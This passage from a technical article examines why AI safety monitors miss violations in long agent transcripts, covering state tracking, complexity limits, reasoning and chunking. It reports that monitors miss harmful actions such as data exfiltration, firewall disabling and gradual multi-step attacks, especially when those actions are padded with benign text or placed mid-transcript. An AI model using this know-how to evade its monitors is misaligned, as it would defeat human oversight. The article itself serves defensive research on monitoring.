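GPT-5.4 also followed only four swaps without reasoning, and seven of the models tested without reasoning could not reliably follow any number of swaps. No formal limit explains these low scores, because four swaps take only two rounds of combining in pairs and these models have far more layers than that.

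The models failed at updating the arrangement after each swap, not at reading the log. At and beyond the point of failure, they named the two locations in the last swap correctly 89% of the time, and when Dai and Fan gave them the final arrangement, they answered correctly 96% of the time. Most of these models could evidently do the updating in writing, since 12 of the 13 models tested with and without reasoning could follow more swaps with it, by a median factor of 4.6.

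### Does a model keep track of the login state?

These tests all rely on the model's answers. Another approach is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the current state from the model's internal vectors. One experiment did this for the login protocol with Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model read about 4,000 synthetic agent sessions, which never stated whether the account had locked. The probe predicted one of six states, the protocol's five plus "rule broken".

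The probe was right 88.6% of the time, compared with 76.9% for a classifier that used only the words of the transcript. The gap was wider where the order of events determined the state, with the probe right 80.8% of the time and no method that ignores order able to exceed 60.4%. The model's vectors therefore contain information about the order of events as well as which events occurred.

The probe could not reliably tell "two failures" from "locked", the distinction that matters most for this rule. When the order of events mattered and those were the only two options, it was right 50.8% of the time, which is about chance. No layer of the model did meaningfully better. In a second set of sessions, stating the rules at the start of the transcript raised the figure only to 56%.

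The probe also predicted "locked" more often as irrelevant turns accumulated. It identified "two failures" 82% of the time immediately after the second failed login, 34% after two to four filler turns, and 10% after five to eight. Its accuracy on locked accounts rose from 59% to as high as 96%. Without a count, the probe may have relied on the time since the last failure, because a locked account stays locked while an unlocked one is likely to change state again soon.

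The experimenters trained two more probes on separate halves of the data to test whether the model had stored a wrong count. The two probes agreed only 34% of the time where the original probe was wrong. They should have agreed more often if the model had consistently stored the wrong count, so the probes were probably guessing.

A few layers of lookups can check the login protocol, so this failure isn't a formal limit. We would expect it if training on short transcripts doesn't teach the right lookups. But the model was only reading, and nobody had trained it to enforce the rule or asked it for a verdict, so counting failures may have been of little use for its task. The result also comes from one small model, and larger ones may keep the count.

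Even a perfect probe would show only that a state is readable, not that the model uses it. In Dai and Fan's six open models, a probe could read the count from the vector at the final position, but changing that part of the vector almost never changed the answer. Replacing whole vectors had a clearer effect. In Gemma 4 26B, they replaced the vectors for the last swap with vectors from a different history and left the text unchanged. The model's answers then matched the other history in 28% to 59% of cases, depending on the setup, compared with 13% to 39% after a dummy edit. The equivalent test for a monitor would be to change the stored login state and check whether the verdict changes with it.

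## How detection changes as real transcripts get longer

Monitors miss more violations as transcripts get longer, even when the violation is a single command. Limits on counting and state tracking can't explain this, because the monitor only has to find one action and classify it as harmful.

### One harmful action in 800,000 tokens

The most direct evidence comes from a project in the Anthropic Fellows Program, published in May 2026. The researchers point out that coding-agent transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens, while earlier monitoring benchmarks rarely included any above 100,000. They built two sets of longer tests:

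- For the needle test, they took a clean Claude Code transcript and added a harmful command to one of the agent's shell commands. The addition either sent some of the user's data to an outside address or downloaded a script and ran it.
- For the padded test, they started from MonitorBench, an existing benchmark, in which an agent maliciously disables a firewall. They joined this material to clean Claude Code transcripts, placed either before it or on both sides.

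Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were tested with a prompt similar to the one Anthropic uses to check transcripts after the fact. The prompt lists categories of harm, such as sabotage and deception, and includes guidance on how suspicious to be. The model must judge whether the transcript contains any of these harms. Its response must open with "true" or "false", so it can reason before the verdict only in its thinking text. With thinking turned off, the verdict comes from essentially a single pass.

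The researchers adjusted the prompt for each model until it flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts. They didn't measure that rate precisely, so their comparisons of one model at different lengths are more reliable than their comparisons between models.

When 800,000 tokens of benign activity came before the firewall attacks, the three models missed them 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts. A miss rate can't exceed 100%, so the model whose rate rose 30-fold missed at most 3.3% of the attacks in the original transcripts, and would have looked almost flawless if tested only on short transcripts. In the needle test, where the attacks were more obvious, all three models also did much worse on long transcripts than on short ones, and none caught every attack.

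The monitors did worst when the harmful action was in the middle of the transcript. With 500,000 benign tokens before the firewall attack and 100,000 after it, a model without thinking detected only 5% of the attacks. Opus 4.6 with extended thinking also got worse, but by much less.

Part of the drop could come from a higher threshold, if the models became less likely to answer "true" about any long transcript. Yes-or-no verdicts can't show whether this happened. If the monitor gave scores instead, the operator could lower the threshold for long transcripts, but this would help only if violating transcripts still scored higher than clean ones. They may not, since *Paranoid Monitors* found that standard monitors rated benign runs as more suspicious than malicious ones beyond 30,000 tokens.

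### What helped

More reasoning usually raised the detection rate, but GPT-5.4 gained nothing from a larger reasoning budget on the firewall attacks preceded by other text, and Opus 4.6 didn't use the larger budget.

The researchers also tried running the monitor repeatedly, each time on the transcript up to a later action. More frequent checks caught more attacks, because some check came while the harmful action was still near the end of the input. *PASTABench* (2026) uses the same arrangement for live monitoring. After each round, its monitor reads the history so far and decides whether to let the agent continue.

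Repeated checks take more computation and give the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. Twenty evenly spaced checks of an 800,000-token transcript process 8.4 million tokens in total, about ten times as many as a single check, unless the software reuses earlier computation. If each check had a 2% false positive rate and the errors were independent, 33% of clean transcripts would trigger at least one false alarm. The real figure would probably be lower, since a monitor that wrongly flags a harmless command once is likely to flag it again. An operator would still have to set the threshold based on the false positive rate for the whole series of checks.

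A method that takes less compute is to insert a reminder after every tool call telling the monitor to look for malicious actions. The reminders helped the monitor detect the obvious attacks in the needle test, but not the firewall attacks when they had 300,000 tokens of clean text on each side.

Fine-tuning worked only on attacks like those in the training data. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 separately on two sets of 65,000-token contexts. The first set contained real transcripts with synthetic one-line attacks. Training on it greatly improved the model's results on the needle test, which closely resembles that data, but made no statistically significant difference on the firewall attacks. The second set contained artificial records, such as a company's spending approvals, with a policy stating which employees needed approval for which transactions. Training on it helped slightly on the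 needle test and made the model worse on the firewall attacks. Adding more varied records of this kind didn't help.

### Why the theorems don't explain the misses

These violations are local. If a monitor can recognize the harmful command, a C-RASP program only has to count its occurrences and check that the count is above zero. Checking whether something has ever happened is at the easiest level of the state-tracking hierarchy. In theory, this should therefore be among the tasks transformers do best, including on inputs longer than those in training.

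At least one monitor, the model whose misses rose 30-fold, also caught most of the same attacks in short transcripts, so it could recognize them from the information available. The extra benign text either kept the model from finding the harmful action or changed how it judged that action. For example, a long history of honest work might make disabling a firewall look like routine maintenance. Asking the monitor to quote the most suspicious commands before giving its verdict would help distinguish between these two explanations.

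**Attention spread over more text.** An attention head has to give the harmful command a much higher score than everything else, and how much higher depends on the length. Suppose the command's score exceeds every other score by 11. Its weight in a text of n tokens is then

e¹¹ / (e¹¹ + n − 1),

which is 86% at 10,000 tokens but under 6% at a million. Raising the margin from 11 to 15.6 would restore the 86%, so nothing prevents a model from finding the command at the longer length. But training on short texts gives it little reason to learn the larger margin.

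Similar-looking text makes the problem worse. If a transcript contains 1,000 ordinary shell commands that each score 4 points below the harmful one, together they get 18 times as much attention as the harmful command.

Some of the best evidence for this explanation comes from ordinary retrieval. In Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), Hong, Troynikov and Huber asked 18 models to find a sentence in a text, then added unrelated material without changing the question or the sentence. Accuracy fell as the text grew, and it fell faster when the sentence had less in common with the question. Adding one sentence on the same topic that didn't answer the question also lowered accuracy, and adding four lowered it further. A monitor's task resembles the harder versions, because its prompt describes broad categories of harm and the transcript is full of commands that look much like the harmful one.

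The spread of attention across irrelevant tokens can't fully explain the performance losses on longer inputs. A wiki entry, also titled *Context Rot*, reports that Du and colleagues (2025) found losses of 13.9% to 85% even when models could retrieve all the relevant information. The losses persisted when the researchers masked the irrelevant tokens. If masked tokens receive no attention, they can't draw it away from the relevant ones. That leaves the distances between the relevant tokens, or their unfamiliar positions, as possible causes.

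Monitors did poorly on actions in the middle of a transcript and succeeded when they checked soon after the harmful action, which supports the idea that position affects detection. But those early checks also covered less text, so the shorter length could explain their success. Chroma tested 11 positions in its retrieval task and found no notable differences. Its models and tasks differed from those in the Fellows project, and the sentence to be found was probably easier to recognize, so position may matter only when the task is hard enough.

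The monitor can also lose track of its instructions. *How Agent Skills Fail under Long Contexts* (2026) tested a coding agent on an audit with 24 fixed checks. With GPT-5.4-mini, the agent passed 8 of 10 runs in a clean context of 10,991 characters but only 3 of 10 when the context held 299,140 characters of relevant material. Twenty runs are too few to establish the size of the effect. Still, losing track of instructions would explain why reminders helped with the obvious attacks.

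**Training on short inputs.** Fine-tuning on the needle test improved results without changing the architecture, so at least part of the problem is in the weights. This doesn't show that short training inputs caused the problem, because the new examples taught the model what to look for as well as how to find it in long inputs.

Monitors are often trained on short transcripts. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 153,581 examples, excluding sequences longer than 32,768 tokens. The model improved mainly on misbehavior similar to its training examples, much as GPT-4.1 did. A cleaner experiment, which nobody seems to have published, would train two copies of a monitor on the same violations, one in short transcripts and one in long ones, and test both on long transcripts.

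### When the transcript does not contain the answer

Some violations leave no trace in the transcript, so even a better monitor can't detect them. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xin Xu proves that the difference between clean and violating transcripts determines how well any monitor can possibly do.

Let P₀ be the probability distribution of transcripts without the violation, and P₁ the distribution with it. The measure of success is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of violating transcripts the monitor blocks and the share of clean ones it approves. Guessing gives 50%. The theorem states that every monitor satisfies

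balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁).

Here TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to any one set of transcripts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same transcript.

If a monitor approves the set of transcripts A, its balanced accuracy is ½ + ½[P₀(A) − P₁(A)]. By definition, the difference in brackets can't exceed the total variation distance (TV) between P₀ and P₁, so balanced accuracy can't exceed ½ + ½TV. A monitor reaches this limit by approving each transcript that is more likely under P₀ than under P₁. When the two distributions are identical, the limit is 50%, whatever the monitor's size or reasoning budget.

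In Xu's example, an assistant serves several customers and may reveal one customer's data to another. Suppose it tells a customer, "Your delivery address is 12 Elm Street." The monitor can't tell whose address that is. Xu draws two values from the same pool and flips a fair coin to decide which belongs to the customer, so transcripts with and without a leak have exactly the same distribution. A leak therefore can't be detected from a single transcript, but a second run can reveal it. If the same request produces a different address when only the other customer's data has changed, the assistant has leaked something.

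Nine models averaged 50.5% when given a single transcript and 50.4% when told to imagine a second run. When given the result of a real second run, they reached 65.8%, and adding an explicit rule for comparing the two runs raised this to 90.0%.

The models also failed to use plainly visible information. In another version, the leaked value was always of the wrong type, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. A 20-line program got every case right, but the nine models averaged 60.9%. Xu tested seven of the models with an extra instruction to check whether the value was of the right type, and their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%.

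Xu then lengthened the sessions from 2 to 64 turns, using synthetic tool calls and results. On a single transcript, average accuracy stayed between 49.6% and 50.3%, as the theorem requires. Seven of the models were also tested with both the second run and the comparison rule. Two of them, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, lost up to 39 points, which is the drop mentioned in the opening section. The other five stayed level or improved by up to 9 points. Since all seven had the information and the rule, the two failures came from how those models handled longer text. The models were older, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so the result is weaker evidence about how many current monitors would fail than about whether length affects models differently.

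### Three causes of a miss

A monitor can miss a violation because the transcript lacks the information, the model fails to retrieve it, or the model retrieves it but computes the wrong verdict. These failures have different remedies, and for the spending limit, three changes to the input would show which one occurred.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause | Example with three payments of $3,100 |
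|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Look for a clean history and a violating one that produce the same transcript | Such a pair exists, and adding the missing record lets a program decide | A summary says "paid the supplier in installments" and omits the amounts |
| Failed retrieval | Keep the relevant events and remove or mask the rest | The verdict becomes correct | The monitor finds the violation when it reads only the three payments |
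| Failed computation | Give only the relevant events, then also give the intermediate result | The verdict is wrong with the events alone and correct with the result | The monitor approves the three payments until it also sees the total of $9,300 |

The test for missing information should not rely on a language model's opinion. Two frontier models judged all 40 of Xu's original cases impossible to decide from one transcript. A simple statistical check then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could beat chance without understanding the leak. Correcting this imbalance overturned three of Xu's findings.

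Monitors are also poor at recognizing when information is missing. When Xu let them answer "cannot verify" on cases that were impossible to decide, they did so only 12.6% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B approved 98% of leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of clean sessions. Some monitoring setups leave out information by design. For example, the monitor in *PASTABench* doesn't see the user's original instructions, so it may be unable to tell whether the user authorized a deletion.

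Removing text in the retrieval test also changes the positions of the remaining events and removes benign history that may have made the monitor less likely to flag the violation. Masking the irrelevant text while keeping every event at its original position would control for some of this. For aggregate and state-dependent violations, the tester should also vary the number of relevant events separately from the total length, so that a failure to add 200 payments isn't mistaken for a failure to find them.

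A model can retrieve the information it needs and still fail at the computation, as in the swap tests by Dai and Fan. The misses in the Fellows project look more like failed retrieval, because the same attacks were easier to catch without the padding. However, the monitors may have found some of the actions and dismissed them.

Newer models still have trouble finding scattered evidence. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, on 100 real coding sessions. Each model read the history up to the point where the user objected to something, and had to identify the decision that needed checking and the evidence for it. When given the raw history, no model scored above 0.59 out of 1 on any of the three measures of success.

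Sun and colleagues then used a program to group the same events by task. Claude Sonnet 5's three scores rose from 0.38–0.48 to 0.48–0.60, while GPT-5.6 Sol's rose by at most 0.06. Grouping adds no information about what the agent did, so Sonnet's earlier misses must have come partly from failures in retrieval or computation. The scores measure whether a monitor notices decisions a user would want to review. Those decisions may break no rule, so the scores aren't detection rates for violations.

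### Violations spread across a transcript

There is very little evidence on how length affects detection when a violation is spread across the transcript. The Fellows project tested only attacks confined to a short stretch, and its researchers expect that attacks with steps throughout the transcript could be harder to detect. To check a spending limit, for example, a monitor would have to find every payment before it could add them up. If it found each payment with an independent probability of 90%, it would find all of 3 payments 73% of the time, but all of 20 payments only 12% of the time.

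The closest experiment used several code changes rather than one long transcript. According to *The Oversight Gap*, Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland (2026) studied attacks spread over a series of changes to the same software project. Monitors were still easy to evade when given more of the raw history. Adding a monitor that tracked suspicious links between changes cut the share of gradual attacks that escaped detection from 93% to 47%. A longer input alone may therefore not help a monitor connect the parts of a violation.

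Some runs are already far longer than any of these tests. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) analyzed one AI research run by Claude Opus 4.7 that generated almost 13 million tokens, about 16 times the padding in the Fellows project. The main agent made 554 tool calls and started 79 sub-agents, which produced 89% of the tokens, and the software compacted its history eight times. A violation in such a run could begin in one sub-agent's log and end in another's.

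OpenAI and Anthropic publish little about how their monitors read runs of this length. Anthropic's sabotage risk report describes limiting monitor calls by checking only a sample of points in a run, which is the approach the Fellows project tested. Neither company seems to have published its monitors' detection rates by transcript length, so outsiders can't tell whether the rates Anthropic reports for synthetic attacks would hold at 800,000 tokens.

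## Letting the monitor reason in writing, and other ways to add computation

A monitor can check more kinds of rule if it writes out intermediate results before its verdict. A transformer that writes down the state after each event can follow the administrator credential through any number of swaps among five accounts. If TC0 ≠ NC1, no fixed number of layers can do that in a single pass. But the written reasoning has to grow with the transcript, and each step adds a chance of error.

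### Why writing adds depth

Within a single pass, information moves only upward through the layers. Suppose a model works out in layer 6 that an account has one failed login. It can combine that state with the next event only in layer 7 or above, and with the event after that only in a still higher layer. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) describes how each update pushes the state into higher layers until the model runs out of them. Combining events in pairs takes fewer layers, but the number needed still grows with the number of events.

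If the model instead writes "one failure", those words become part of its input, and every layer can use them. A 40-layer model that writes 100 tokens can apply up to 4,000 layers in sequence, although each token carries only a small result forward.

### What more steps make possible

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) relates the number of steps a transformer writes before answering to the standard classes of problems it can solve. The paper's constructions assume averaging hard attention, log precision and a slight change to how layers normalize their vectors.

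| Written steps | What a transformer can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | Comparing a total with a limit |
| Proportional to log n | At most the problems a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n | No known problem where these steps help |
| Proportional to n | Track every finite-state system | Following swaps among five accounts |
| Proportional to n² | Decide whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links | Tracing an uploaded archive to a customer file when each file may combine several others |
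| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P | Any rule that a program can check in polynomial time |

A few written steps therefore add little in theory. Log n steps are not enough for the archive example unless two complexity classes that most theorists consider different are equal.

No fixed rate of writing is enough for every rule, either. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that some problems take more than n steps but can be solved in n^1.01, and that the same holds for any exponent above 1. Merrill and Sabharwal's results alone give a much coarser separation, between t steps and t⁹. Le and colleagues narrow the gap by adding dummy symbols to the input, so that the same number of steps becomes a smaller power of the input's length. This method doesn't work below n steps, so it can't show whether slightly longer reasoning helps a monitor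 that writes much less than one step per event.

### The login protocol, one state at a time

In the construction for n steps, the model reads the whole log, then writes the state after each event in order. It computes each state from the previous one, which it has just written, and the next event, which an attention head looks up.

The head finds the right event by matching the number of states written so far with each event's position in the log. Averaging gives the model these counts as fractions such as 1/k. The model rescales each fraction into a vector of length 1 whose direction depends only on k. Two such vectors have a dot product of 1 only if their counts are equal, so the right event gets the highest attention score. The feedforward network then looks up the new state. For the login protocol, the lookup table needs only 25 entries, one for each combination of the five states and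 five kinds of event (reads, writes, logouts, successful logins and failed logins).

The table below traces the two logs from the opening section, which contain the same events in a different order.

| Event | First log | State written | Second log | State written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | No failures | | No failures |
| 1 | Login succeeds | Logged in | Login fails | One failure |
| 2 | Logout | No failures | Login fails | Two failures |
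| 3 | Login fails | One failure | Login succeeds | Logged in |
| 4 | Login fails | Two failures | Logout | No failures |
| 5 | Login fails | Locked | Login fails | One failure |
| 6 | Login attempt | Violation | Login attempt | Allowed |

The same method works for the administrator credential. If the last written holder is A and the next entry swaps A with D, the model writes D. If the entry swaps B with C, it writes A again. With five holders and ten possible swaps, the table covers 50 cases.

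Merrill and Sabharwal prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. *Learning Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought State Tracking in a Solvable Transformer Model* (Forner, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that small models can learn this kind of procedure. Forner, Kühn and colleagues trained a simplified one-block transformer on sequences of states produced by permutations. Its attention learned to fetch the next permutation, and its feedforward part learned to apply it to the current state. But the next permutation was always a fixed distance away. In an agent transcript the distance varies, so a monitor has to find the next relevant event some other way.

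### What it costs

A model reads its input in parallel but writes one token after another. Suppose it writes ten tokens for each event, enough to name the event and the new state. The median session in the Claude Code and Codex logs has 25 tool calls and would take 250 tokens. The 99th-percentile session has 1,438 calls and would take about 14,000. A log of 10,000 events would take 100,000 tokens, or about 17 minutes at 100 tokens per second.

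Each new token also attends to the whole transcript and all the tokens written before it, so every step takes more computation when the transcript is long. The monitor can write fewer tokens by writing only when the state changes, but it still has to find every event that changes the state.

### How short the reasoning can be

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that some checks require a chain of thought whose length grows at least in proportion to the number of events. Parity, or whether a count is odd or even, is one such check. The proof covers transformers in which each head attends to exactly one position.

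The proof extends Hahn's argument about parity to written tokens. Once some events are fixed, each written token depends on only a bounded number of the remaining events. If the chain of written tokens is much shorter than the log, fixing a few more events determines every written token, including the verdict. Some toggles are still not fixed, and changing them can change the right answer.

Under this attention model, a monitor tracking a finite-state system needs either no written steps or a number proportional to the input's length. It needs none for the login protocol, but the number grows with the input for the dry-run toggle and the credential swaps.

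The result depends on the attention model. With heads that average, the eight-layer construction described earlier computes parity with no written steps, so the theorem doesn't rule out a short chain in a real transformer. But such a solution may be hard to learn. Amiri and colleagues cite work by Hahn and Rofin showing that, without written steps, a transformer needs very precisely tuned weights to compute parity on long inputs. Writing out the intermediate results greatly reduces the precision needed.

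Amiri and colleagues also trained transformers on parity for inputs of up to 500 symbols, with chains that kept only every k-th intermediate result. The models succeeded when k was at most about 3. If that ratio held for a log of 10,000 toggles, the chain would need about 3,300 intermediate results. The theorem gives only the rate at which the required chain length grows. In a log of 10,000 events with 50 toggles, the monitor would need to write intermediate results only for the toggles, if it could find them all.

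### Small errors over many steps

Suppose a model makes a mistake on 0.1% of steps, independently. The chance that all n steps are right is then 0.999ⁿ, which is 98% for 25 steps, 24% for 1,438 and about 0.005% for 10,000. To have a 99% chance of completing 10,000 steps without a mistake, the model would need an error rate of at most about one per million steps.

A mistake doesn't always make the verdict wrong, though. Some events send different states to the same new state, which erases earlier errors. For example, the monitor will have the right deployment target after reading that the agent set it to production, whether it previously had staging or testing. Toggles and swaps never erase errors this way, because they always keep different states different.

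| Rule | What happens after a slip |
|---|---|
| Deployment target | The next time the agent sets the target, the error disappears |
| Login protocol | A successful login or a logout corrects a wrong failure count, but if the monitor wrongly writes "locked", the error persists |
| Spending limit | The total stays wrong, which matters only if the error moves it across the limit |
| Dry-run toggle | The state stays reversed until another slip reverses it back |
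| Credential swaps | The monitor follows the wrong account until another slip happens to correct it |

For the toggle, the final state is right whenever the number of slips is even, which has probability (1 + 0.998ⁿ)/2 after n toggles. That is 57% after 1,000 toggles and almost exactly 50%, the same as guessing, after 10,000.

The monitor has to judge every restricted action, not just report the final state, so it can give wrong verdicts along the way even under a forgiving rule. If it misses the third failed login, for example, it will write "two failures" for a locked account. It will then allow the next login attempt, which is a violation, and write "locked" only after that attempt fails.

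Checkpoints limit how far an error can spread. Suppose the system itself records the true state every 100 events. The monitor can start from the latest record, so it never has to get more than 100 steps in a row right. At a 0.1% error rate per step, it succeeds at least 90% of the time. It can also compare its own state with the next record and repeat any stretch where the two disagree. In a log of 10,000 events, it would repeat about ten of the 100 stretches on average. The comparison misses errors that cancel out before the next record, and a second attempt may repeat the same mistake.

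*Limited Reasoning Space* (2026) describes a reasoning method that resets its state when it detects that the chain of reasoning has drifted. For a monitor, it is safer to reset to a state recorded by the system than to one the model worked out, which may already be wrong.

### Is there a limit of 20 to 30 steps?

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argue that transformers can't reliably track exact states for long, even when they reason in writing. They gave 12 models a list of 8 to 16 items and asked for a series of swaps between neighboring items to reach a target order. Accuracy fell below 50%, a point they call the deterministic horizon, when the shortest solution had between 19 and 31 swaps, depending on the model. GPT-4o solved 87.5% of problems that needed at most 10 swaps but only 6.6% of those that needed more than 50.

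Asking for longer reasoning raised accuracy by only about one point. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 correct solutions raised it by less than one point on problems that needed more than 20 swaps. When the models could call an exact solver, they scored 76% to 94% on these harder problems, compared with 17% to 42% without it. Guo and colleagues conclude that the limit comes from the models' architecture.

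Unlike a monitor, the model in this task has to find the moves as well as apply them. A second test in the paper is closer to a monitor's task because the model simulates a machine with 4 to 16 states on a given input. The four models with reported horizons still fell below 50% at 21 to 29 steps, so the search for a solution can't fully explain the failures.

Newer results don't fit a general limit of 20 to 30 steps. In Dai and Fan's tests, GPT-5.2 with reasoning followed at least 700 swaps among four objects. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 27 in Guo and colleagues' main test, yet in Dai and Fan's tests it followed 131 swaps without reasoning and at least 328 with it. The frontier models in StateBench tracked harder systems of up to 16 variables and fell to chance somewhere between 400 and 4,300 assignments.

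Some of this difference comes from the tasks. Four objects are easier to track than 16, and Dai and Fan supplied the swaps. Guo and colleagues also ran the reasoning models at medium effort and limited visible output to 8,192 tokens, though few of the failed answers they examined had hit that limit. Still, Opus 4.5 followed hundreds of swaps, so the architecture does not impose a fixed limit near 27 steps.

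The evidence for the proposed mechanism is also thin. Guo and colleagues suggest that errors become more frequent because attention spreads out as the reasoning gets longer. They estimate that the spread they measured accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors that their model requires. The fine-tuning result comes from one small model.

Their measurements of individual steps are more useful for judging a monitor. A model made an error 3.1% of the time after a correct step and 8.9% of the time after an incorrect one, so errors are not independent. At a constant 3.1%, the chance of an error-free chain falls to half after 22 steps, close to the horizons they found. GPT-5.2 was still right more often than wrong after 700 swaps, which requires an error rate of roughly 0.1% per swap or lower. At 0.1%, its chance of making no errors would fall to 95% after about 50 swaps, and it would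 almost certainly make at least one error in 10,000.

### When reasoning makes a monitor worse

Reasoning can't help with a rule that is hard for reasons other than a lack of computation, and in *PreAct-Bench* it lowered monitoring scores. Each case in this benchmark is a plan of 5 to 10 steps, and half of the plans lead to an unethical act. The monitor reads only the steps before the act and predicts whether it will follow. Monitors are scored by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct.

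| Qwen3 model | F1 without reasoning | F1 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.667 | 0.585 |
| 4B | 0.510 | 0.493 |
| 8B | 0.727 | 0.627 |
| 30B-A3B | 0.796 | 0.588 |

The smallest model's score of 0.667 is what a monitor would get by flagging everything, so the drop in its score doesn't show that it lost skill. The 8B model became more cautious about flagging. Its miss rate rose from 32% to 45%, but if 8% of cases were unethical, the share of its flags that were correct would rise from 45% to 83%. These figures imply that its false positive rate fell from about 7% to 1%. Many operators would consider that a good trade for the extra misses.

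The 30B model missed 52% of the unethical cases with reasoning, compared with 27% without, but the share of its flags that were correct hardly changed. GPT-5-mini classified the Qwen3 models' reasoning on missed cases and mostly found that the models had trusted official-looking procedures or judged each step separately.

Reasoning did bring the 8B and 30B models' estimates of the likelihood of harm closer to human ratings. The benchmark also doesn't require counting or tracking state over long stretches, so its results are weak evidence against written reasoning for the login protocol. In the Fellows project, more reasoning usually raised detection on long transcripts. An operator therefore has to test reasoning separately for each kind of rule, at the false positive rate the monitor will use.

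### Adding depth without writing

A model with more layers could combine more updates in pairs. Mozer and colleagues report a 2025 proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that a model can track any finite-state system through n events if its number of layers grows in proportion to log n. But models with dozens of layers may already be deep enough for real transcripts, so adding more would not help if training doesn't find the right weights.

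**Looped layers.** A looped transformer runs the same layers several times, which adds depth without adding weights. If the number of loops grows with log n, the transformer can do the same pairwise combining in far fewer sequential steps than writing one state per event. With a fixed number of loops, it has the same limit as any transformer of fixed depth. Mozer and colleagues list several methods that improve a trained model's reasoning by looping its layers, without further training. They point out that looping doesn't allow indefinite state tracking, because the state keeps moving to deeper layers.

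Another option is to add padding tokens, which are meaningless tokens such as dots, before the verdict. These let the model do more computation in parallel, but no more steps in sequence. A fixed-depth transformer with polynomially many padding tokens therefore stays in TC0, and if TC0 ≠ NC1, it can't track five accounts through transcripts of every length. In Amiri and colleagues' parity experiments, dots helped much less than written intermediate results, even when there were many more dots than input symbols.

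**Recurrent layers.** A recurrent layer can track a state in its fixed-size memory without writing anything. Not every design can do this. According to Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, Gated DeltaNet can express state-tracking tasks that transformers can't if it has a small extension, while two other recurrent designs, Mamba and linear attention, cannot. With the extension, each token updates the memory matrix S by the rule

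Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ αₜ(I − 2βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + vₜkₜᵀ.

Here I is the identity matrix, αₜ and βₜ are numbers between 0 and 1, and kₜ and vₜ are vectors computed from the token, with kₜ of length 1. When αₜ and βₜ are close to 1, the part in parentheses acts like a mirror. If kₜ points along one coordinate, the mirror toggles that coordinate by reversing its sign. If kₜ points along the difference between the coordinates for accounts A and D, the mirror swaps the two.

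The extension is the factor of 2. Without it, the layer can shrink a coordinate but can't reverse its sign. Merrill and colleagues note that Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 all use Gated DeltaNet without the extension, so a model with recurrent layers doesn't necessarily have this ability.

Recurrent models have a fixed-size memory, so they are weak at recalling details from long texts. A monitor looking for an invoice that was paid twice has to store every invoice number, and attention is better at that. In StateBench, Gated DeltaNet stayed accurate up to 64,000 assignments on every level except swaps.

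**Hybrid models.** A hybrid uses both attention and recurrent layers. Merrill and colleagues prove that hybrids can express some tasks related to running code that neither transformers nor Gated DeltaNet can express alone, and found that hybrids learn these tasks in training. Their 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo Hybrid, has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. For a text of 32,000 tokens, each recurrent layer stores about 1 MiB, compared with 128 MiB for a common type of attention layer.

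The best comparison for Olmo Hybrid is Olmo 3, a similar transformer. On RULER, a general test of long-context ability, Olmo Hybrid scored 76.9 at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9 when both used the same method to extend their context. With a different method, Olmo Hybrid reached 85.0. At 4,000 tokens, it did slightly worse than Olmo 3. These results make hybrids promising for long transcripts, but RULER doesn't measure whether a monitor catches violations.

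## Splitting the transcript into chunks

An operator can also keep the same monitor but give it less to read at a time. The software cuts the transcript into chunks, sends each one to a separate monitor call, and combines the answers. This addresses the problem with long inputs that Martin and Roger found in the Fellows project described earlier (*Classifier Context Rot*). If the software cuts a transcript of 800,000 tokens into 20 equal chunks, each call reads only 40,000 tokens of it.

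Splitting a transcript into chunks can prevent a monitor from checking rules that depend on several chunks. Suppose the monitor must flag payments that total more than $9,000, and three payments of $3,100 fall in different chunks. If each call processes one chunk and returns only "fine" or "suspicious", all three calls return "fine" because each payment is far below $9,000. Combining these answers can't recover the total, because three payments of $100 would have produced the same answers.

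Chunking can also cause false alarms. If the user approves a deletion in the first chunk and the agent carries it out in the twelfth, the twelfth call includes the deletion but not the approval. Including the user's instructions in every call fixes this with little extra compute. As with repeated checks, the operator also has to set a stricter threshold for flagging. If errors are independent, flagging no more than 2% of clean transcripts with 20 calls each requires a false alarm rate of about 0.1% per call.

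### What each call has to return

*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu et al., 2025) separates three ways a chunked system loses accuracy. The reports may leave out something the answer needs, even if every call does its job perfectly; the model that combines the reports may make a mistake; or a call may misread its chunk. The share of the ideal score that the system keeps is the product of three factors, one for each kind of loss.

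If each call returns only a one-word verdict, even a better model could not check the spending limit, because the verdicts leave out the amounts paid. If each call instead returns the amount paid to each supplier, the combining step can add the amounts. Xu and colleagues give the example of finding the second-smallest number in a long list. Each call has to return the two smallest numbers in its chunk, because the two smallest numbers overall might be in the same chunk.

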